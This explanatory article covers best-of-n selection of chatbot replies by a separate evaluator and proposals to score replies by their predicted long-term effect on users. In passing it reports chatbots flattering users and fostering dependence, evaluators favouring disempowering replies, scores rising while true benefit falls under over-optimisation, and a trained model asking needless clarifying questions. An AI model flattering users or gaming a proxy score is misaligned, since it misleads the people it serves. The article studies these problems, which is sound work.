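# Choosing language-model replies by their predicted effect on the user

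## How best-of-n selection with a separate evaluator works

A language model builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely continuations, so two runs on the same message usually give different replies. Best-of-n selection makes use of that variety. One language model (the generator) produces n candidate replies, a second model (the evaluator) scores each one, and the system sends the user only the candidate with the highest score.

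In most published work, the evaluator's score estimates how much a person reading the reply would like it. Some proposals would have it estimate the reply's impact instead, meaning the difference the reply makes to the user's later state compared with another reply. A reply might leave someone better informed a week later, more dependent on the chatbot, or sorry to have followed its advice. Nobody can observe these effects when the reply is chosen, so the evaluator's number is a proxy score for the reply's true benefit, the good it actually does the user. Supporters want systems to send the reply with the best predicted effect. Others would use such predictions only to hold back harmful replies, and still others would rather train good conduct into the generator. Much of the disagreement is about what the selection step can do.

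### One message, three drafts

Suppose a user has been dating someone for four months. The other person texts every day, but has never introduced the user to any friends and changes the subject whenever the user asks where the relationship is going. The user describes this to a chatbot and asks for reassurance that everything is fine.

The generator drafts three replies. The comforting reply is that plenty of couples move slowly and daily messages are a good sign. The questioning reply starts with an acknowledgment that the waiting is hard, followed by questions about what the user would like to be true by the summer and what happened the last time the subject came up. The blunt reply is that four months of avoiding the question is already an answer.

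It is not obvious which draft the system should send. The comforting draft is good advice if the other person is shy and bad advice if they are stringing the user along. The reply the user would rate highest tonight may also differ from the one they would be glad of in a month. Suppose an evaluator trained on people's immediate ratings gives the comforting draft 0.8, the questioning draft 0.7 and the blunt draft 0.3 (the figures are invented). The system sends the comforting draft. An evaluator that predicts how the user will look back on the reply after a month might score the questioning draft highest, and the system would then send that one, even though the generator and the three drafts are the same.

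### The selection rule

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the selection rule. Given a message x, the generator produces drafts y₁ to yₙ, each independently of the others. The evaluator computes a score r(x, yₖ) for each draft, and the system sends the draft with the highest score. With n = 1, the rule has no effect because there is only one draft to send.

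The generator writes each draft without access to the others, so it may produce a similar comforting reply in fourteen of sixteen drafts. Three attempts won't always yield three clearly different drafts. How much the drafts vary depends on the generator and on its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word.

The rule also uses only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the winner unchanged. A best-of-n system therefore always sends a reply, even if all sixteen drafts are poor. The selected draft only has to score higher than the other fifteen.

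*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes soft best-of-n, a variant in which a high score makes a draft more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. Turning one parameter up brings selection closer to always choosing the highest-scoring draft, and turning it down brings the output closer to what the generator would produce without the evaluator.

### Reward models and prompted evaluators

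Engineers build evaluators in two main ways. One is to train a model, called a reward model, on examples of preferred replies or on user behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual method. Engineers take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then show the model pairs of replies to the same message, labelled to show which one a person preferred, and adjust it until the preferred reply tends to get the higher number.

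The standard formula for this training is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to both scores would fit the training data equally well, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, note that raw scores are not comparable from one message to another. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares drafts for a single message, but it matters for any method that uses a fixed cut-off.

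People often disagree about the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Although they trained and monitored their labellers closely, the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement could well be lower for advice about an ambiguous relationship, because there is no source text to check it against, as there is for a summary.

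The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model with a rubric. The operator gives it the user's message, a draft reply and written criteria, such as "mark this reply from 1 to 10 for how well it helps the user understand their situation". This needs no training data, and the operator can change the target by rewriting a sentence. Liu and colleagues trace a related practice to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model critiques replies against a list of written principles and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two. They report that feedback from language models can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. They also warn that bias or overconfidence in the evaluator carries over into whatever the system optimises, which is why many systems keep some human supervision.

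A reward model gives each draft a fine-grained score in a single pass. A model that marks drafts out of ten against a rubric will often tie several of sixteen drafts for first place, so the system needs a rule for breaking ties. Designers can read the rubric, but its wording does not determine how the model will apply it. With a reward model, they have to infer from its scores what it has learned to reward. Either evaluator can be used to select for impact if the reward model's training labels or the rubric's criteria concern what happens after the conversation.

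### Selecting a reply and retraining the generator

Best-of-n doesn't change the generator's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a language model behaves. If the operator switches off the evaluator, the generator behaves exactly as it did before.

The main alternative to best-of-n uses the same evaluator during training. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes replies, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the training signal for a reply is its score minus β times the logarithm of its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the original ones. After training, the generator needs only one draft per message and no evaluator. The extra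 computing is done once, during training, whereas best-of-n requires it for every message.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made an early comparison of best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n mainly to measure how far one can optimize for an evaluator's score before people stop agreeing with the evaluator, selecting from as many as 2,048 summaries. When they matched the two methods on average score, labellers found the summaries similar in quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

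A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made best-of-n their preferred way of producing answers in *WebGPT*. They gave the language model GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum, with references. They started with a model that imitated human demonstrations of browsing and answering. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, human labellers preferred the result to the starting model's answer 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning version's answer only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little.

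Some of that advantage probably comes from the task. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts allowed the system to visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found with hindsight. A chatbot gets no such benefit when it answers a personal question from what the user has told it. They also note that reinforcement learning made the generator's output less varied, which gives a selection step less to choose from.

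A developer can also use best-of-n to produce training data instead of live replies, by generating many drafts, keeping those with high scores and training the generator on them. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used best-of-n this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, sets the procedure as an exercise on school mathematics problems, with a control in which the student also trains a model on drafts picked at random. If the evaluator's picks do no better than the random ones, the evaluator or the drafts are giving no useful signal. The same check would suit a live selection system.

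### What more drafts buy

The expected score of the best draft rises with n, the number of drafts. If the scores of the generator's drafts for a given message follow a normal distribution, the number of standard deviations by which the expected best score exceeds the mean depends only on n. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate this number as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The approximation agrees with exact calculation to about a hundredth. The table below gives the exact values, along with three other quantities that depend on n.

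| Drafts (n) | Winner's average lead over the mean, in standard deviations | Upper limit on KL divergence, in nats | Highest possible win rate against a single draft | Chance of at least one good draft if 3% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 99% | 95% |

The gains from extra drafts shrink quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 4 drafts to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations, and raising it by about the same amount again takes another 84 drafts. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) proves that for any distribution of scores with a finite mean, each further draft raises the expected best score by no more than the previous one did.

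A standard deviation here is the spread of scores among the generator's drafts for one message. If all the drafts for the relationship question are mild variations on the comforting reply, that spread is narrow, and a lead of 1.77 standard deviations may amount to slightly better wording. The score is also a proxy, so how much the user benefits from a higher one depends on the evaluator. Selecting too hard can cause over-optimisation, where the true benefit falls while the score still rises.

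The gain can also be expressed as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected reply outscores a single fresh draft. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate cannot exceed n/(n+1). The n drafts and the fresh one are all equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draft does so once in n+1 times on average. For n = 64 the limit is 98.5%, and best-of-64 reaches it on the evaluator's own scores if there are no ties. In *WebGPT*, human labellers preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single draft 68% of the time. Part of the gap reflects errors in the reward model, and part reflects disagreement among people over answers of similar quality.

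### How far selection moves the replies

The third column of the table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the replies that the system sends have drifted from what the generator would have sent unaided. Each reply has a ratio, which is the probability that the selection system sends it divided by the probability that the generator alone would write it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the replies that the system sends. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that selection has not changed the probability of any reply.

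The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the generator is log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation ranks every reply the generator could write by its score and gives each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, but the best of n drafts has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning drafts gives log n from the factor n and −(n−1)/n from the factor uⁿ⁻¹.

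This formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, as Beirami and colleagues showed after researchers had for some years quoted it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator scores higher. As n grows, the system sends the higher-scoring output almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing and gives 3.62 at n = 100. The formula is close to the true divergence when every individual reply is very improbable, so that the same text hardly ever appears twice among the n drafts, as with long chat replies. If replies are grouped by their gist, such as comforting, questioning or blunt, the divergence between the distributions of these groups can be no larger than the divergence in exact wording and may be much smaller.

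Drift therefore stays within a known limit for any given n, and the limit rises slowly as n grows. Best-of-n also cannot make any reply more than n times as likely as it was. If the generator writes a particular blunt reply once in 1,000 runs, a best-of-16 system will send it at most 16 times in 1,000, however highly the evaluator scores it. These limits are a safeguard, since a small divergence implies that the generator keeps most of its abilities, but they also restrict what selection can achieve. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI calculated that reaching a divergence of 10 nats, as its reinforcement learning runs had on tasks such as summarisation, would take about 60,000 drafts per message.

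### When the pool holds no good draft

An evaluator can only choose from what the generator has written. If a share p of the generator's drafts are good, the chance that n drafts include at least one good one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the best reply to the worried user is a well-judged questioning one, and 3% of drafts are like that. Sixteen drafts will include at least one only 39% of the time, and otherwise even a perfect evaluator has to choose something else. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes 99 drafts. If only one draft in 1,000 is good, a hundred drafts will include a good one less than 10% of the time.

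Sriraman and Block measure an evaluator by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two typical drafts, and a system by its win rate. They find that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method that can only sample from the generator and score the results. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it judged evaluators by the squared error of their scores and systems by average true reward. The newer measures suit conversation better, because people can say which of two replies they prefer but can hardly score either. However, the optimal n becomes very large when the generator rarely writes good replies, and a larger n makes the outcome more likely to depend on the evaluator's errors.

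In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a study for the AAAI conference of 2026, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured this by asking language models to rewrite texts to order, for example to make a passage harder to read and slightly longer without changing anything else. Fixed formulas scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A rewrite's error was its distance from the requested point on those four scales, so a perfect rewrite scored zero. Rewrites that landed at random levels had a median error of 0.770. A single attempt by GPT-4.1, a much larger model than the one they used for selection, had a median error of 0.429.

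Chang and colleagues then drew between 4 and 128 rewrites for each request from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and kept the one with the smallest error. With four rewrites, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. Each further doubling reduced the median by at most 0.031, so going from 4 to 128 rewrites reduced it by at most 0.155. They called the method "effective but costly" and concluded that the generator could write well-aimed replies but rarely did.

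They also retrained the small model by reinforcement learning on an easier, two-scale version of the task. The average error was 0.300 for a single draft from the original model, 0.210 for the best of 128 drafts, and 0.119 for a single draft from the retrained model. However, unintended changes, such as a text becoming more formal when the request concerned only its difficulty, made up a slightly larger share of the total change after retraining than under best-of-128.

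This study favours selection because its evaluator used the same formulas that defined success, so the proxy score and the true goal were identical. The slow progress therefore reflects only the difficulty of searching. Selection with an evaluator that estimates impact would require the same search and add the evaluator's own errors. Stronger generators may write good replies more often than the 8-billion-parameter model did, in which case a smaller n would be enough, but how often today's generators produce a well-judged answer to a message like the one in the example would have to be measured separately.

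A system could also ask the generator for one comforting, one questioning and one blunt draft. This would guarantee some variety in the pool, but the drafts would no longer be independent draws, so the formulas in the table would not apply.

### Cost and delay

Best-of-n selection takes more computing because the system generates and scores n drafts for each reply it sends. To send a 300-word reply, a best-of-16 system generates about 4,800 words, all of which the evaluator has to process. Nakano and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more drafts. They found that a moderate number of drafts was most efficient, and that the number rose with model size. The efficient combinations included 4 drafts for a model of 760 million parameters, 16 for one of 13 billion and 64 for one of 175 billion. Raman and colleagues note that n may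 need to be as high as 10,000 to compete with methods that retrain the generator, although 64 was plenty in *WebGPT*. An evaluator that simulates the rest of the conversation before scoring each draft would multiply the computing required again.

A server can write the drafts side by side, so sixteen need not take sixteen times as long as one. Jacobson and colleagues explain why they still take longer than one. The batch isn't finished until its longest draft is. If one draft in twenty runs long, a batch of sixteen contains at least one long draft 56% of the time. A busy server may also not be able to start all sixteen at once, and each additional draft slows the others a little.

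With plain best-of-n, the user also cannot read a reply while the generator is still writing it, as chat services commonly allow, because the system cannot choose a draft until it has complete drafts to compare. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, scored only complete summaries. In the running example, the comforting and questioning drafts might well open with the same sympathetic sentence and not differ until the third.

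Researchers have found partial ways around this. Jacobson and colleagues describe Speculative Rejection, which estimates final scores from unfinished drafts and abandons the weak ones early. Beirami and colleagues discuss block-by-block selection, where the system picks the best continuation after each stretch of text, and report that it generally achieves a similar balance between score and drift with a tenth as many drafts. Both methods depend on scores for partial text being informative. That may be a reasonable assumption for fluency or politeness, but it is more doubtful for impact, because a reply's effect on a person can depend on its last line.

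### Adapting the number of drafts

A fixed n wastes drafts because easy messages need few and hard ones need many. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with 50 drafts to divide between two prompts, an easy one on which 95% of drafts succeed and a hard one on which 5% do. If each prompt gets 25 drafts, an average of 1.72 of the 2 prompts get at least one successful draft. The average rises to 1.87 if the system first draws 10 drafts for each prompt and then gives the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has no success yet.

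Their method, AdaBoN, applies the same principle to graded scores. It draws a small first batch for every prompt, estimates the distribution of scores from it, and then assigns the remaining drafts one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they tested it on 12 pairings of a generator with a reward model, and it was competitive with fixed allocations that had budgets 20% larger. AdaBoN saves drafts only when several prompts share a budget. Jacobson and colleagues observe that for one user waiting on one reply, it uses the whole budget anyway and takes about twice as long, because it draws the drafts in two rounds.

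Jacobson and colleagues designed their own rule for when a single user is waiting. The system draws a first batch and records how long the batch took and how good its best draft is. It expresses quality as a percentile u among all the drafts the generator might write for that message. The expected improvement from N further drafts is N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1). If the best draft is at the 90th percentile, 16 more drafts should add about 5 percentile points. At the 99th percentile, they should add less than a tenth of a point. The system draws a second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the cost of the drafts and the predicted wait. It predicts the wait from the first batch, since a server that was slow a moment ago is probably still slow.

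The rule was tested in simulation, with real reward-model scores but artificial delays, to measure how much it reduced a combined total of drafts and waiting time while matching the quality of a fixed best-of-40. When waiting time carried no weight, the reduction was 10%. When waiting time carried a heavy weight and larger batches took proportionally longer, the reduction was 28%, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When batch size did not affect delay, there was almost no reduction. The reductions were limited largely because the system has to estimate u from a few scores. If it had known the true percentile, the 10% reduction would have been 25%.

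Any such rule makes the wait less predictable. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* advises against adaptive n where response times must be steady, as in real-time robot control. A chat service can tolerate more variation, but an operator that promises a maximum wait would still have to limit the size of the second batch, or skip it when the server is busy.

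## The case for sending the reply predicted to help the user most

Under best-of-n selection, the evaluator's criterion determines which reply the user receives. Most evaluators measure immediate approval, which works for a summary or a piece of code, because the reader can soon tell whether it is good. But people also ask chatbots about relationships, moral dilemmas and long-term plans. On these questions, an evaluator trained on approval will tend to choose the reply they enjoy reading over the one that helps them. Supporters of selecting for impact conclude that the evaluator should instead estimate the reply's later effect on the user.

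*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people trust a good mentor or therapist because that person is willing to say unwelcome things. Current chatbots have instead learned to tell people what they want to hear. The paper cites studies in which language models endorsed users' questionable accounts of events far more often than people did, and others in which users readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. In another study, flattering models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for other people's benefit.

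There is also some direct evidence that evaluators can favour disempowering replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. On artificial test messages, an evaluator trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes ranked the more disempowering reply higher. The study leaves open whether users are being short-sighted or have a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. If the wish is lasting, asking the same users a month later might not change the ranking much.

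### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose changing three defaults in current training: when success is measured, whose interests count and how the assistant behaves. Developers now measure success at the end of the turn, but they would measure delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress towards the user's goals. Present methods track the current user's satisfaction, to which Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, damage to shared facts and unequal treatment of groups in who gets affirmed or challenged. Today's assistants comply unless a safety rule stops them, whereas the proposed assistant could disagree if it gave a reason and let the user overrule it.

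They do not want to impose this on everyone. They think immediate preference remains a reasonable target for coding, summarising and search, but that providers should offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can opt into for help with their lives. In that mode, the user would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. The user with the evasive partner might get the comforting draft from a concierge and the questioning draft from a coach.

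The paper gives a similar example, in which a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A model trained on single replies answers that the other person is probably just busy. That reply is fine on its own, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and an evaluation of single replies would not penalise it. An evaluator would therefore need some record of earlier conversations to tell a first request from a tenth.

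Anderson and colleagues argue mainly for a change in how developers train models, and the conference's listing of *Position* likewise includes a call for researchers to reconsider training objectives. They argue that product design can't solve the problem while the underlying model stays the same, because the added features would keep working against a model trained to please. The same criticism could apply to best-of-n, which also leaves the model unchanged, because a model trained for approval may write few drafts worth selecting.

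Their argument about what to measure also applies to selection, as do two of the three training signals they describe. The signal that takes the fewest resources is a set of behaviours that psychology links to well-being, which an evaluator can look for in a single reply. The second takes more resources. It is a value model, which uses the part of a conversation that has already happened to predict how the conversation will turn out, so it could score a draft added to the end. The third takes the most resources and compares whole conversations by their outcomes. It cannot score a draft directly, because the rest of the conversation has not taken place, but it can supply labels for training an evaluator.

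Selection would even suit an opt-in mode in some respects. According to the paper, the weight on each aim should change with the context and the chosen role. A provider could do that by pairing one generator with a separate evaluator for each role. It could also test an impact evaluator on a few thousand volunteers and switch it off if the results were bad.

### Four designs for an impact evaluator

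The designs differ mostly in where their labels come from and in how much work they do for each draft.

| Design | What the evaluator receives | Labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric of helpful behaviours | Conversation so far and draft | None to run it, later outcomes to validate it | Research to show that the behaviours help |
| Prediction of the user's next action | Conversation so far and draft | Logged behaviour, such as continuing or reacting | Small, since the logs already exist |
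| Simulated continuation | Conversation, draft and a description of the user or their goal | A score for each rehearsed conversation | Several rehearsals for every draft |
| Prediction of a later outcome | Conversation so far and draft | Users' answers days or weeks afterwards | Slow, sparse and costly labels |

### Scoring behaviours thought to help

Anderson and colleagues give three examples of behaviours to look for in a reply: helping the user tolerate ambiguity without resolving it too early, inviting them to consider another person's perspective, and keeping emotional support separate from agreement. An operator could put these into a rubric for a prompted evaluator.

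In the running example, the comforting and blunt drafts both score badly on ambiguity, because the first treats all as well and the second treats the relationship as going nowhere. The questioning draft leaves the matter open, so it would probably score highest. But it would probably also score highest for a user who has already answered those questions twice and now needs an opinion. A rubric has to specify when a behaviour helps, and psychology may not offer rules that precise.

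Researchers also have to show that the behaviours lead to the outcomes. In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo distinguish four things to measure: what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it, and how it affects them. In their example of autonomy, the behaviour might be asking guiding questions before offering answers, and a validated psychological survey of users would measure the impact. Researchers would then need evidence connecting each level to the next. A rubric measures only behaviour, so without that evidence its score shows little more than that a reply resembles good advice.

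Lehman and Ngo also suggest collecting the judgements of counsellors and therapists, who have spent their careers watching how people's lives develop. A therapist could choose the better of two replies, and these choices could train a reward model in the usual way. This would cost more than using a rubric but much less than following users for years.

### Predicting what the user does next

Commercial systems most often train the evaluator on logs. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app for conversation with fictional characters, did this. Chai used three kinds of label: whether the user sent at least K more messages after a reply, whether the user pressed a button to regenerate it, and the user's star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The company had 50 million partial conversations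 and did not have to pay anyone to label them. The evaluator worked best when it received the last 256 tokens (word pieces) of the conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator that Meta trained to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand receives one, so the researchers raised the share of Love reactions to a tenth in the evaluator's training set of a million examples.

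Heart reactions were chosen as the signal partly because they predicted later use. Users whose share of heart reactions on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds. A supporter of impact scoring could similarly look for immediate behaviours that predict a better outcome, such as lower regret a month later. This would still show only a correlation, since cheerful people may both give more hearts and keep using an app regardless of what it tells them.

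The design's weakness is that the same behaviour can follow a helpful or an unhelpful reply, and it is impossible to tell which from the app's logs alone. A user who returns the next day may have received good advice or may have begun to depend on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. A user who leaves may be bored, or may have gone to have the conversation with their partner that the reply recommended.

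### Rehearsing the rest of the conversation

Another approach is to play each draft forward and see where the conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed a score of this kind, which they call the multiturn-aware reward. It needs a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Let h be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, m a draft reply, g the user's goal and f the turns that follow. The score is

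MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)],

where R* rates the whole conversation and E is the average over the ways it might continue. Nobody can list every continuation, so the system samples a few. In their experiments Wu and colleagues used three samples per reply and let each run for at most two further turns, a turn being one user message and one answer.

R* is the sum of a task score and an experience score. The task score compares the final product of the conversation with a reference solution, for example by running tests on the finished code. The experience score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engaged with the user, minus a penalty of min(λ × tokens, 1). The token count covers what the user has to read and write, and λ is the penalty per token. For coding, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reached its limit of 1 at 2,000 tokens.

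One of their cases involves a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without mentioning any other requirements. Draft A supplies code immediately, and on its own initiative converts everything to lower case and deletes common words. Draft B asks which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. Suppose that one of draft A's three rehearsals ends in working code, that each uses 1,600 tokens and that each gets 0.4 for engagement. Its score is 0.33 − 0.80 + 0.40, or about −0.07. Suppose that two of draft B's rehearsals succeed, with 1,200 tokens and 0.8 for engagement. Its score is 0.67 − 0.60 + 0.80, or about 0.87. (These figures are invented, but the formula and λ are the real ones.)

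When Wu and colleagues scored the two replies in their actual case, an evaluator of immediate helpfulness gave a higher rating to A, which looked more complete. A task score for the reply alone was zero for both, because A's code was wrong and B had no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for B. In the real conversation that began with A, the user simulator corrected some of A's assumptions but the final code still failed, while the one that began with B ended in code that passed every test.

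Wu and colleagues used the reward to train a model, not to select live replies. They compared the trained model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the same base model instructed to ask questions. The trained model's task performance was 18.5% higher in relative terms, averaged over document editing, coding and mathematics. Absolute levels were low, with accuracy on the mathematics problems rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. On document editing, rewards that looked ahead one to three turns worked better than any reward for the immediate reply.

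In a study with similar results, 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent 10.4% lower than with the base model. Participants complained that the base model agreed with nearly everything they said, and that the version instructed to ask questions kept repeating them. They gave these ratings during and just after the session, so the ratings measure how well the session went rather than any lasting benefit.

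The trained model also sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which delay an answer for someone who is worried at midnight. On a separate test of question answering, it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did ask for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions, 53% compared with GPT-4o's 15%.

The algorithm in *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) begins with almost the same steps a live selector would need. It draws N candidate replies, continues each for K steps with a user model, and has an evaluator score the branches. It then stores the results as training data, whereas a live selector would send the user the highest-scoring reply. The computation adds up quickly. With 16 candidate replies, three simulated continuations of each, and two further turns per continuation, the system would write up to 96 simulated user messages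 and 96 more replies before the user received anything.

The harder problem is giving the simulator the user's goal, g. In the document-editing experiments, the simulator's instructions included the document that would satisfy the user. It was also instructed to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stop once it had what the user wanted. The assistant's questions helped because the simulator could answer them from the document. A live system has no finished document to give the simulator, and a question about a relationship has no reference solution.

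Newer simulators use other information. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the simulator a statement of the user's intent and limits the conversation to five turns. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) gives it some of the person's earlier messages and a summary of their stable traits written by another language model. Either kind of information would make the rehearsal sound more like the user, but it wouldn't show what the user's partner is thinking. If the simulated user replies that the partner stormed out the last time the subject came up, the simulator has generated that detail without evidence.

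Rehearsal may still be useful here. The simulated user could give different answers across several samples, and a good draft leads to a good conversation under most of them. The draft that asks a question has that advantage, since the next reply can adapt to what the user says. Every rehearsal starts from the same history, so the method also compares drafts directly, as the definition of impact requires. Wu and colleagues contrast this with learning from past conversations, where a reply may look successful only because of the kind of user who received it. But the comparison is still between simulated futures, and two turns cover a few minutes. To estimate a reply's effect next month, the evaluator would have to predict it from the end of the rehearsal, or the simulator would have to play the user looking back on the conversation.

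### Predicting how the user will look back

Asking users directly is the design closest to the aim. Anderson and colleagues recommend opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate models and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. For research studies, they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. For a particular decision, a more specific question would be better, such as whether the user regrets what they did.

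Engineers could use these answers to train an evaluator. Each follow-up gives one outcome for one conversation. The engineers cut the conversation off after each of the chatbot's replies and train a value model to predict the outcome from each shortened version. When a new message arrives, the system adds each draft reply to the conversation, uses the value model to predict the outcome, and sends the draft with the highest prediction. Running the value model takes no more time or compute than running an ordinary reward model, because the engineers already waited for the outcomes when they collected the labels.

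In training, developers can use such a model to spread a late reward over earlier replies. Potential-based shaping, a standard technique that Anderson and colleagues mention, rewards each step for the change in predicted value. With best-of-n, ranking the drafts by predicted value after the reply picks the same winner as ranking them by the change, because all the drafts start from the same conversation and so from the same value. The paper adds that shaping only assigns credit, and someone still has to decide which outcome is worth predicting.

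Labels would be scarce. If 5% of users opted in and one in five of those answered a month later, a million conversations would yield 10,000 labels, each covering all the replies in a conversation. Most of what happened to users in that month would have nothing to do with the chatbot. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with a product, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions. Much of the case depends on how accurate such predictions can be.

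*SAGE* (2026) describes a live system that already selects system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot follows, by how many users return the next day. In each cycle, one to three new prompts that have passed a clinical review are tested against the current one for about 48 hours, and the best becomes the new standard. This is much easier than scoring single replies, because each prompt affects many users and the operator can compare averages. However, next-day return is ambiguous, as any engagement measure is.

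Lehman and Ngo point out that nobody can wait decades for feedback, so they want research into short-term measures that predict long-term well-being. Ngo suggests a compromise in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*. Just after each interaction, users would rate how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. A public table would rank AI products by the results. She accepts that data over many years would be better but considers self-reports a workable balance between relevance and cost. These immediate ratings would still miss the case that worries Anderson and colleagues, in which a user feels reassured at first but regrets it months later.

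### Systems that have run at scale

Companies have used evaluators on live traffic for several years, nearly always to increase engagement. These systems show that evaluators work outside a laboratory.

In 2023, Chai's generator was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels. The evaluators were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the smallest had 124 million parameters. The system used best-of-4 selection, which means it generated four replies and sent the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues report that this made conversations up to 70% longer and, in tests with groups of at least 10,000 new users, raised retention by more than 30%. The two figures come from different tests. Their paper is a rough draft, with an X in place of some numbers.

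The most informative experiment ran for 30 days and compared three evaluators that differed only in what they predicted. The table gives changes relative to the same chatbot without an evaluator.

| What the evaluator predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
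| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The evaluator that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. With margins of about 4.5 percentage points on the retention figures, the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be chance. Retention is not the same as well-being, but the result supports the argument that the choice of label matters, and that a signal measured within a minute of a reply can be a poor predictor of outcomes over the next month.

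At Chai, choosing among sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by 13.6%, but each second of artificial delay shortened them by about 3%, and the company stayed with four. Increasing the training data tenfold helped more than twice as much as increasing the evaluator's size tenfold. When the evaluator predicted star ratings, aiming for at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while aiming for four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones, which would weaken the case for ranking the acceptable drafts.

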